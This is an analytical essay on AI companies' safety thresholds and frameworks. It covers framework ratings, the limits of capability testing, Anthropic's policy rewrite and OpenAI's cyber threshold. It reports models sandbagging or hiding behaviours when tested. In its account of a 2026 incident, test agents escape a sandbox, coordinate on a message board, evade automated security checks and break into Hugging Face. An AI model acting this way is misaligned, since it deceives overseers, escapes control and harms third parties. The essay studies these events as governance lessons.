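Of all the statements, the experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). They firmly rejected letting companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and were mildly against letting governments do so alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include companies, governments, academics and the people affected (1.08). The survey did not cover whether thresholds are a suitable tool, so these figures show how experts would design thresholds more than how much they trust them.

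### Ratings of the published frameworks

Few companies have stated limits that outsiders could verify. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (December 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. Scores could range from 0%, for not mentioning a practice, to 100%. Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two others reviewed the scores for consistency.

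The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On risk tolerance, meaning the most risk a company is willing to accept, Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. xAI quantified severity as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But no company combined severity with a probability, so a reader could not tell whether it would accept a 1 in 100 chance of such an event or only a 1 in a million chance. Nor did any company set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum share of attempts in which users may trick a model into answering a forbidden request.

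Companies can also make a limit harder to see by rewriting it. Google DeepMind's framework once had a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI research, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The next version compared the pace only with "historical rates". The company may have had a good reason for the change, but outsiders now have less to check a model against.

These scores measure only what companies have promised in writing, because Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks. A company with careful but unwritten practices would score badly, and one that breaks its promises could score well. Stelling and colleagues also did not judge whether a threshold was low enough. They disclose that SaferAI helped one of the companies, G42, write its framework, which came third.

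The criteria are demanding for such a young industry, which partly explains the low scores. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could improve a lot by learning from each other. In risk analysis, which covers tolerances and thresholds, the same copying would get them only to 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods for this part may not exist yet.

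The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) later reached similar conclusions. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, using SaferAI's indicators for the part on safety frameworks. Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while DeepSeek and Mistral, which had not published full frameworks, failed. The experts weighted the indicators as they saw fit, so their grades cannot be compared with SaferAI's to tell whether frameworks had improved.

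The index still recommends that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make their thresholds measurable, and that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with numbers tied to risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) described Anthropic's limit as qualitative the year before.

### What capability tests can miss

A precise limit is of little use if a company cannot measure how close its model is to it. Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that a capability test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Success shows that the model can do the task, but a model that fails may still be able to do it if the testers did not try hard enough, which researchers call under-elicitation.

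Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing a dangerous task on each independent attempt. Testers who try 10 times have about an 82% chance of seeing only failures. A user who tries 200 times has a 98% chance of at least one success. Users may also give the model better tools than the testers had, or train it further. In the SaferAI ratings, OpenAI scored 90% for explaining how it would draw out a model's full abilities, but five companies scored zero.

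More attempts do not help much if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly recognise tests. A model could then act more safely than it would with a real user, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. This is a worse problem than under-elicitation, because all 200 attempts could fail for the same reason. Collman and colleagues add that researchers have sometimes caught a model hiding a worrying behaviour. They conclude that testers may have only a short time to detect some abilities before models learn to conceal them.

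Tests can also become too easy. A benchmark is saturated when the best models answer nearly every question correctly, and according to the Future of Life Institute, this happened increasingly often in the first half of 2026. Suppose a company sets its threshold at 60% on a benchmark and its new model scores 98%. The company knows the model has crossed the threshold but not by how much, and it can no longer use the benchmark to measure how far the model is from any higher threshold. It can write harder questions, but then it has to work out how scores on the new test relate to scores on the old one.

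### A hypothetical limit at 40-hour tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person needs to do them. In spring 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

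Suppose a company had set a limit at 40 hours. Because 40 falls within METR's range of 8.5 to 55 hours, the company could not tell from the test whether the model was past the limit.

Now suppose the true figure is 16 hours and that it doubles every four months as the company releases new models, which is close to recent estimates of the trend. The company would reach the limit in

4 × log₂(40/16) ≈ 5.3 months.

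If the company's executives reviewed the risk every six months, they would read at one meeting that the model was at 16 hours and at the next that the newest one was at about 45. The uncertainty makes planning even harder. The company would have about nine months before reaching the limit if it started from 8.5 hours, but would have passed it nearly two months ago if it started from 55.

Task length also doesn't measure risk. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a model that can do a week of programming may be little help with a biological virus. A model that manages only 5-hour tasks could be more dangerous than one that manages 50-hour tasks if it has weaker safeguards or access to a power company's controls. Before using a task-length limit, a company would have to explain what harm a 40-hour model could do that a 20-hour model could not.

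### Early-warning lines

Companies can account for the time between tests by setting a second threshold below the limit. Google DeepMind, for instance, planned to set an "alert threshold" on its tests that a model would cross if it might reach a critical capability level before the next round of testing.

The early-warning line depends on the growth rate in the 40-hour example. Task length doubles every four months, so in six months it would grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8. The company should therefore act when it measures a task length of about 14 hours (40/2.8). A model at 16 hours has already crossed that line, although it seems to be far from the 40-hour limit.

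This calculation assumes that the measurement is exact. The top of METR's interval is about 3.4 times its estimate, and allowing for an error of that size would lower the line to about 4 hours. That is probably too cautious, since METR can measure shorter tasks more precisely. The company could also raise the line by testing more often. With a test every two months, the line would be at about 8 hours even with the same allowance for error. Frequent and precise testing therefore benefits a company commercially, because it lets the company go further before it has to respond.

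Few companies commit to a testing schedule. Of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed, only Anthropic specified both a time interval and an increase in computing power that would trigger new tests, and seven scored 10% or less on this point. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Collman and colleagues object that nobody knows how often is enough, because a dangerous ability could appear suddenly between two tests. An early-warning line works only if abilities grow smoothly enough for the company to anticipate them.

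### Getting the result to the people who decide

Companies usually test a model most thoroughly before releasing it, but by then they have already decided to train it and perhaps to let their own staff use it. If the model is dangerous during training or internal use, a pre-release test comes too late to inform those decisions. Collman and colleagues criticise Anthropic for having standards for deployment and security but none for training. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before many employees have access. The surveyed experts strongly supported testing before deployment (1.46) but gave less support to testing during training (0.83).

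The result also has to reach someone with the authority to act on it. OpenAI's staff send a report on each model's capabilities to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations to the company's leaders. The leaders can decide without the group, though the board of directors can reverse their decision. At Amazon, the testers report any model that exceeds a threshold to the head of model development, the chief security officer and the legal counsel. Stelling and colleagues found no structured reporting of this kind in the frameworks of xAI and Cohere. Google DeepMind used to name the three internal councils involved, but later referred only to the "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can't tell who would receive a warning.

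Important information can get lost before it reaches the board. In the 40-hour example, a summary that gives the result as "16 hours" and the limit as "40 hours" suggests a comfortable margin. If the summary gives the same test result as "8.5 to 55 hours", the board can see that the model may already be over the limit. Outside testers could correct a misleading summary if they were free to publish their own, but none of the twelve companies promised not to interfere with outsiders' findings.

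### Tying the limit to a response

Most of the frameworks set out who decides whether a model may go ahead and on what basis, and ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% on this. But only four scored as high as 50% for committing to halt development if safeguards prove inadequate, and some of those left themselves considerable room to continue. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system. Meta's threshold applied only if its model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so it could stop applying if a rival released a similar model.

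Developers have since weakened some of these commitments. Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company justified its rewritten policy of February 2026 mainly by arguing that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own.

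Even a company without competitors could hesitate to bind itself, because its measurements may be wrong. The surveyed experts were neutral (0.00) on a strict rule against deploying a model that exceeds a risk threshold, mainly because they did not trust the estimates. They showed more support (0.83) for a pause when a model exceeds a capability threshold and the company lacks adequate safeguards.

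The company could match its response to the strength of the evidence. It could commit to testing again and starting to build safeguards once a model crosses an early-warning line. If the limit then fell within the range of plausible results, the company could restrict access to the model, and it could halt development if the safeguards were not ready in time. Executives may find it easier to commit to a modest first step than to an immediate halt, and they would still have to act before the model reached the limit.

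Companies sometimes need to revise a threshold as they learn more. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, explaining that the new version better tracks the threat it is concerned about. Such a change can make a threshold more accurate, but it also prevents direct comparison with earlier results. If a company reported its latest model's results against both the old and new thresholds, readers could see whether the margin had changed because of the model or the wording.

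### When nobody knows the bounds

Everything so far assumes that a company has some idea of which dangers to measure, which Collman and colleagues doubt. Their paper is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, though they speak only for themselves. They argue that engineers building a bridge can estimate the worst that could happen, but in frontier AI development, "you don't know the bounds you're working in."

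A list of dangerous capabilities includes only those that somebody has thought of. Even for a known danger, a company may be watching the wrong ability. In an example from Collman and colleagues, a model might be able to help engineer a pathogen because it has deep practical knowledge of biology, can learn any skill quickly, or is very good at planning and delegating. A company that tests only the model's knowledge of biology could miss the other two. Collman and colleagues compare this to a minefield where most companies try to avoid the mines they can detect, but hardly any have a plan for the rest.

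A company that cannot locate the boundary could still mark the whole uncertain zone and treat its near edge as the limit, just as people can mark off a minefield without knowing where each mine is. In the 40-hour example, it would respond as soon as it could no longer rule out that the model was past 40 hours, which was already the case for Claude Mythos Preview. Uncertainty would then count against proceeding, but better tests could narrow the zone and let the company go further. The safety margins in the EU's Code of Practice apply the same idea on a smaller scale, and Anthropic has used the term "zone of ambiguity" for a similar situation. Collman and colleagues ask for something close to this when they say that companies that cannot detect missed dangers should make highly conservative decisions.

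The reply is convincing for dangers that a company knows about but cannot measure well. It is weaker for dangers that nobody has thought of, because the company doesn't know where to set the boundary. A general measure such as task length might help a little, even though it is a poor measure of any particular risk. Abilities tend to improve together, so a model whose general ability has jumped may also have gained dangerous abilities that nobody is testing for. A company could treat such a jump as a reason for caution even if the model passed every specific test, though this would sometimes hold back a harmless model.

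A wide zone would also be hard to maintain. If a company releases a model inside it and nothing goes wrong, the next release will seem safer than it is. Staff may stop taking the zone seriously unless the company keeps explaining why it is there and narrows it when the evidence allows.

The main disagreement is about how far the uncertain zone extends. Collman and colleagues think disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with today's understanding, and they suspect an honest estimate would show that current development is unacceptably risky. If they are right, treating the whole zone as off limits would mean stopping much frontier work. A company that thinks the zone starts further ahead could publish its estimate of the total risk and the reasoning behind it. None of the five companies whose frameworks Collman and colleagues reviewed had described a process for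 producing such an estimate.

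## How developers' own thresholds have worked in practice

Anthropic and OpenAI have both had to act on limits they set for themselves. Anthropic's limits led it to build safeguards it might otherwise have put off, but in February 2026 it replaced the most demanding limits before its models reached them. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that a model had reached the highest cyber level in its framework, and released the model two days later with stronger protections. The most serious incident OpenAI has found involving its own models happened that July, mainly because of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and that its thresholds barely covered.

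### Anthropic's if-then commitments

Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Its models were then little more than chat programs, so the policy had to cover dangers they did not yet pose. It used if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of ability, for example in helping someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, each set numbered as an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

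In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards. The safeguards for deployed models were mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from making chemical or biological weapons. To meet this standard, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, believes the company would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) without something like it. Good defences needed help from many teams with other priorities, such as the engineers who ran the classifiers and the staff who dealt with customers' complaints about false alarms. All of them could see from the policy that the company's leaders wanted this done. Anthropic also wrote a report for its board and the public on how it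 met the standard. When somebody proposed loosening a filter or exempting a customer, colleagues would point out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in the next version of the report. Having to explain such changes is a practical defence against the slow weakening of safeguards that Rasmussen described.

Karnofsky helped to invent such policies and works for Anthropic, so he may be inclined to see them as successful. But he says he is unsure whether these particular defences were worth the effort, and he thinks the results for security were mixed. A threshold can make it clear when staff must act but leave them unsure what to do, and staff at Anthropic disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it should stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model's weights, while others had a lower standard in mind. The company concentrated on a few measures,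 such as limiting how fast data could leave its network, and may have neglected more ordinary security work as a result.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic activated these safeguards without knowing whether its models had crossed the threshold. The models passed most of the biology tests that Anthropic could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity".

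It sought better evidence by supporting an extensive wet-lab trial, in which people do practical laboratory work. The results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

Suppose a trial takes nine months and a company releases a stronger model every three months. When the results arrive, the model in the trial is three releases old. If it helped novices a great deal, its successors probably do too. But if it gave little help, that is only weak evidence that the newest model is safe, because the newest model is stronger.

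The ambiguity did limited damage inside Anthropic, which added the safeguards as a precaution, but it did more to undermine the company's hope that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act. A company that can say only that it has failed to rule out a danger has a weak case for asking its rivals to make large sacrifices. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that models would cross early enough for the world to respond but late enough for the danger to be obvious.

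### What it costs to declare a crossing

Crossing the next thresholds would have required much stronger safeguards. People generally took ASL-4 and ASL-5 to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers. RAND, an American research organisation, judged the highest of its own security standards to be "currently not possible" in a report that Anthropic cites. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to reach this kind of protection in time except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or by slowing it about as much. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years.

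Under Anthropic's old policy, the people who assessed the models knew that an unfavourable finding could badly harm the company. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result. GovAI lists this incentive among the company's reasons for rewriting the policy and notes that it could have given a misleading picture of the risk.

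A simple model shows how the incentive works. Suppose a company thinks there is a probability *p* that its model has crossed a threshold. Declaring a crossing costs the company *C*. If the model has crossed and the company doesn't declare it, the company loses *L* through lawsuits, lost customers and so on. A company that considers only its own finances will declare a crossing when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*.

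Suppose *L* is $20 billion. If crossing the threshold requires new filters that cost $1 billion, the company will declare the crossing as soon as *p* exceeds 5%. If it requires a pause that costs $15 billion, the company will wait until *p* exceeds 75%. If the available tests can never make the company more than 50% sure, it will add the filters but never pause, even though the threshold is worded the same way in both cases.

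This fits what happened at Anthropic fairly well. The company acted on weak evidence when the safeguards were manageable and rewrote its policy when they were not. A law requiring the pause would not remove the incentive to avoid finding that a model had crossed the threshold if the company still did the measuring. Having someone else make that decision, or requiring a less burdensome response first, would help more.

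Karnofsky also warns that employees who think a safeguard is unreasonable may work hard to meet its letter and forget its purpose. This is a danger for boundaries as well as rules, because an engineer will probably treat a standard that seems pointless the same way whether a legislature or the company imposed it.

### Risk Reports and a roadmap

The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic published on 24 February 2026 separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promised to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. It turned much stronger security, meant to stop states from stealing model weights, into a recommendation for the industry, and it dropped the implied promise to pause.

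Anthropic added two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for security, alignment and other areas. Anthropic will grade its own progress toward these goals, which it describes as ambitious but achievable and does not treat as binding. Every three to six months, it also publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the overall risk from its models and explains why the company decided to proceed. The report also covers models used only inside the company if Anthropic decides they could add significantly to the risk from its public models.

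A Risk Report should be easier to write honestly than a declaration that triggers a pause, because Anthropic can say that the risk is high without shutting anything down. Of the four conditions for a visible boundary, Anthropic improved the measurement and the reporting by weakening the response. Nobody outside the company has to agree with a typical report. GovAI points out that the policy requires an independent review only if a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. If Anthropic proceeds partly because its rivals are taking similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the report.

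### Whether Anthropic moved the boundary

Critics say that Anthropic moved the boundary when it began to constrain the company. Some recall employees describing the policy as a firm commitment, and argue that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the terms whenever they become inconvenient. Some people had also relied on the promise in making career decisions. In their view, the policy helped Anthropic's reputation while the higher thresholds were far away, and the company dropped the burdensome part as its models approached them.

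Anthropic's defenders can point to an escape clause in the old policy. According to GovAI, the clause applied in 2023 only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer on the verge of causing a global catastrophe, but the policy's second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. The commitment to pause was therefore conditional from the beginning and became more so, although GovAI agrees that Anthropic let people believe it was binding.

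The timing supports parts of both accounts. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, three months before Anthropic activated ASL-3, so a bad test result just before the rewrite cannot have been the original reason for it. Anthropic also kept the safeguards it already had. But Anthropic says it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels because it expected great difficulty meeting their requirements on its own. This is close to what the critics allege, even if the company's reasons were good.

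Anthropic's thresholds for AI systems that do AI research are the clearest case of a boundary that moved. Under the old policy, one threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model reached it, the company had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy has a single, higher threshold, which is a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. When a model reaches it, Anthropic promises only to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap.

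Researchers at GovAI disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports. On balance, though, they prefer honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep. They also suggest less demanding promises that Anthropic could still have made on its own, such as requiring board approval to deploy any model above a certain capability level.

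The preference for honesty seems right, since a false boundary could lead other people to relax their precautions. But a promise that Anthropic was unlikely to keep still had some value, because breaking it would have attracted attention. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies deployment will probably cause less alarm than a broken promise would have.

### OpenAI's cyber threshold

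OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for cyber capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

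OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it requires them during development too, and under its framework it must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough. Like Anthropic, OpenAI had not yet defined its hardest standard when it published the framework. It expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level.

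As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having High capability in February 2026. Six months later, while testing Astra, its next major model, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September, 25 days after that announcement, OpenAI had gathered more evidence and concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

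OpenAI acted before the final verdict. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it applied its strictest controls to Astra and extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. In mid-August, many training and evaluation jobs were still paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems. A careful company should treat a zone of ambiguity this way. However, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the break-in at Hugging Face as another reason for strengthening safeguards at that time, so it is hard to know how much the threshold would have achieved alone.

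OpenAI broadly released Astra on 3 September with protections that OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could mistakenly slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

In practice, "halt further development" set a condition that OpenAI could satisfy by writing a standard and deciding that it had met it, though somebody reading the phrase in 2025 might have expected a Critical model to stay in the laboratory for a long time. This may have been reasonable if the protections work, and a ban on any release would have given OpenAI a strong reason not to declare that a model had crossed the threshold. Outsiders could see that Astra had crossed it, but nobody independent of OpenAI had to confirm that the response was sufficient.

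### A break-in during a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, kept for internal use, could exploit software flaws. The test took place in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran it without the filters that block dangerous cyber work in its products. AI agents running on these models reached the public internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that the agents were trying to find solutions to the test.

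OpenAI ran this test to find out how dangerous its models were, and the test caused the damage. Rasmussen's measuring channel normally only observes the hazardous process, but here the measurement was part of that process. Better measurement of a boundary can therefore add risk, particularly when testers remove safeguards to see a model's full capabilities.

An assessment of the finished product could have correctly found a model safe for customers without revealing that OpenAI was running the same model much more dangerously in its own laboratory. OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for its coding product. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test fell to less than 1% of its previous level.

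### Which documents covered the test

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies to new or updated deployments, including important agents used only inside the company. OpenAI can also choose to apply it to a model still in development if it forecasts a severe risk. A research prototype in testing does not clearly fall into either group, and the framework leaves unclear cases to the company's Safety Advisory Group. So OpenAI had a published threshold for the ability involved, but was not clearly required to apply it at this stage.

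In the framework's entry for High cyber capability, OpenAI had already warned that a model able to act on its own for long periods and get around sandboxes or monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. But the safeguards the framework lists against such behaviour are for large-scale internal deployment.

It is also unclear how the framework would classify the research model. OpenAI describes agents that found new flaws and attacked well-protected systems without authorisation, which closely resembles the definition of Critical. Yet it called Astra the first model it had designated Critical. It may have a good reason, since many agents cooperated in July and mainly attacked one company, whereas part of the definition requires a model to succeed against many systems. *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Astra did not take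 part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The legal duties have a similar gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU's duties to secure a model and report serious incidents apply once a company has put the model on the market. OpenAI never marketed the research model that did most of the work in the breach. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice also covers development, but it may not extend the law to such a model. The summaries of internal-use risks that California requires, normally every quarter, could have shown that the testing programme was risky, but they could not have warned anyone in time, because the break-in began only three days after the agents reached the internet on 8 July.

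OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document on the company's legal obligations, has a broader scope. It defines systemic risk to include severe harm from developing, storing or using a model. This definition can cover a sandbox test, but it does not specify when the person on duty should stop one.

OpenAI and Anthropic now keep their legal compliance documents separate from their voluntary policies. OpenAI says its *Preparedness Framework* includes practices that go beyond the law, while its governance document covers specific legal obligations. Anthropic likewise has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. If a state can punish a company for breaking the promises in one document, the company has a reason to put its more demanding promises in the other, though the separation may just make the documents easier to use.

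### Warnings that did not stop the test

OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble well before July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The table is based on OpenAI's account.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Who saw it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission and left messages for each other | An internal team | Training and testing continued |
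| 27 June | A security tool detected suspicious activity, which staff traced to the cyber test | On-call staff | They advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal service, which had broken down the night before | Incident responders | OpenAI shut the service down, made repairs and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity linked to the same test | Security staff | OpenAI stopped the test and connected it to Hugging Face's break-in on 20 July |

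The ban on internet access was a very clear boundary. A team saw agents cross it in May, about six weeks before the break-in, but that did not automatically stop anything. A simple action rule, such as "stop the run if an agent reaches the internet", would probably have been more useful then than a better estimate of the model's capability. Hale and colleagues see the same advantage in action rules during emergencies.

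OpenAI also acknowledges that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the agents' message board in early July, or understand its significance, although other employees had seen it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* adds that the company at first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem and only later understood how far the models' own misaligned behaviour had caused it. A computer security expert and an alignment expert could each have seen part of the problem without recognising the whole.

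Stopping the test would not have been enough without good reason to believe it was safe to restart. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI blocked the routes to the internet that it had found. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents got online again by another route. This fits Rasmussen's warning that if one dangerous act is prevented, another will often cause the accident.

The agents were also under a kind of pressure. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board came from this unsolved group. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting results by forbidden means, and that models probed systems outside their tasks more often as one training run went on. This resembles drift, with the reward for finishing a task in place of a delivery bonus. Closing one route did not remove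 the unsolved tasks or the models' habit of using forbidden means.

Outsiders know less about the decisions in May and June than about the break-in. OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Every warning that OpenAI could have used to prevent the break-in came before that period. The two groups found that the agents had evaded automated security checks but made less effort to avoid humans, The Next Web reports. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The report does not explain, for example, why the on-call staff thought the test could continue on 27 June. That explanation would help other developers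 more than most of the technical detail.

### What OpenAI paused and changed

OpenAI shut down the research model and its close relatives within days of making the connection, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of that model and others derived from it. In August, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for its latest models intended for deployment. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence about safety. These decisions caused considerable costs and delays, which the company was willing to accept after an accident.

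OpenAI also expanded its programme for reading models' reasoning, one of its best monitoring tools, to cover training and evaluation. Before July, the programme had concentrated on internal coding, not research tests. According to Help Net Security, the extra computing power needed is about 20% of what the monitored activity uses.

Under a new rule, OpenAI expects the responsible teams to pause an activity after a serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, the on-call staff could let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Now staff need evidence that it is safe to continue, so they should pause if they are uncertain. The rule prescribes a response to a visible boundary that previously lacked one.

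OpenAI tested the expanded monitoring on a recording of the July events. The monitoring raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the monitoring works, because OpenAI already knew what it had to find.

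A better test came on 20 September, when a model in training got around its network restrictions and reached the internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Work had continued after the same kind of breach in May. The sandbox failed both times, but in September the failure was visible to someone who was expected to act on it.

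OpenAI has since extended formal review to more of this earlier stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use and another before release. The company also trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually try to escape, to check that the isolation still works. This continual testing is close to Rasmussen's advice to keep testing the assumptions behind a safety analysis after a plant opens. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

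OpenAI employees can now report suspected incidents through a new process. The company plans to disclose straightforward cases within 6 business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, though complex ones can take longer, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. These deadlines are an ordinary documentation duty that the company has imposed on itself. They could make a difference if they get an observation like the one in May to people who can stop the work. The internal alert and the power to pause matter more than public disclosure, which after 12 business days would still have been too slow in July, when the agents got from the internet into Hugging Face in three days.

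## Whether a visible boundary restrains competing developers

A developer that knows exactly where disaster begins has good reason to stop short of it if it would suffer enough of the damage itself and expects its rivals to stop too. Frontier developers are rarely in that position, because they know the limit only roughly and much of the harm would fall on other people. The pressures toward the boundary that Rasmussen describes also grow stronger when a rival can take customers from any developer that slows down.

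### Fifty steps toward an unknown limit

In a simple example, a developer improves its models in equal steps and earns 5 from each. At some point, a step crosses a limit and causes a disaster that costs the developer 100 and ends its progress. If the developer knows that the 31st step crosses the limit, it stops after 30, because the next step would earn 5 and cost 100.

Now suppose the developer knows only that the limit is equally likely to lie at any of the next 50 steps. The first step has a 1 in 50 chance of crossing it, so the expected loss is 100/50 = 2, which is less than 5. If nothing happens, 49 places remain, and the second step has an expected loss of 100/49, or about 2.04. The expected loss rises to 5 only when 20 places remain. The developer therefore takes 30 steps, which gives it a 30/50 = 60% chance of crossing the limit.

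The developer judges the odds correctly. On average it earns 106.5 from its steps and loses 60 to the disaster, for a profit of 46.5. Planning further ahead would not make it stop earlier. This is a pure case of drift, because each step is reasonable by itself but together the steps will probably end in disaster.

Better measurement would help. If tests narrowed the uncertain zone to 30 steps, the developer would take 10 of them and have a 33% chance of crossing the boundary. If tests narrowed it to 20 steps or fewer, the developer would have nothing to gain by entering the zone.

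The result looks worse once other people's losses count. Suppose five parties, the developer and four others, would each lose 100. The first step earns 5 but has an expected loss to the group of 500/50 = 10, so the group would not want even that step. A developer that counts only its own losses still takes 30 steps, expecting to gain 46.5 while each of the other four expects to lose 60. A lab gets the benefit of moving faster but bears only part of the danger it adds, a problem that *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calls the hazard externality.

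### A rival who will cross anyway

Even an exactly known limit may not restrain a developer if stopping would not prevent the disaster. Suppose everyone loses 100 once anyone crosses the limit, and a rival is certain to cross. The developer will lose 100 whether it stops or not, so it may as well cross too and gain 5.

If the rival might stop, the developer's restraint has some value. Suppose the rival stops with probability *q*. Crossing then earns 5 but adds an expected loss of 100*q*, so the developer should stop if *q* is above only 5%. With four rivals acting independently, restraint prevents the loss only if all of them stop, so the developer must think each one at least 47% likely to do so (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). If crossing earned 50 instead of 5, that figure would be 84%. Each developer therefore needs more assurance about the others as the number of competitors and the gain from crossing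 increase.

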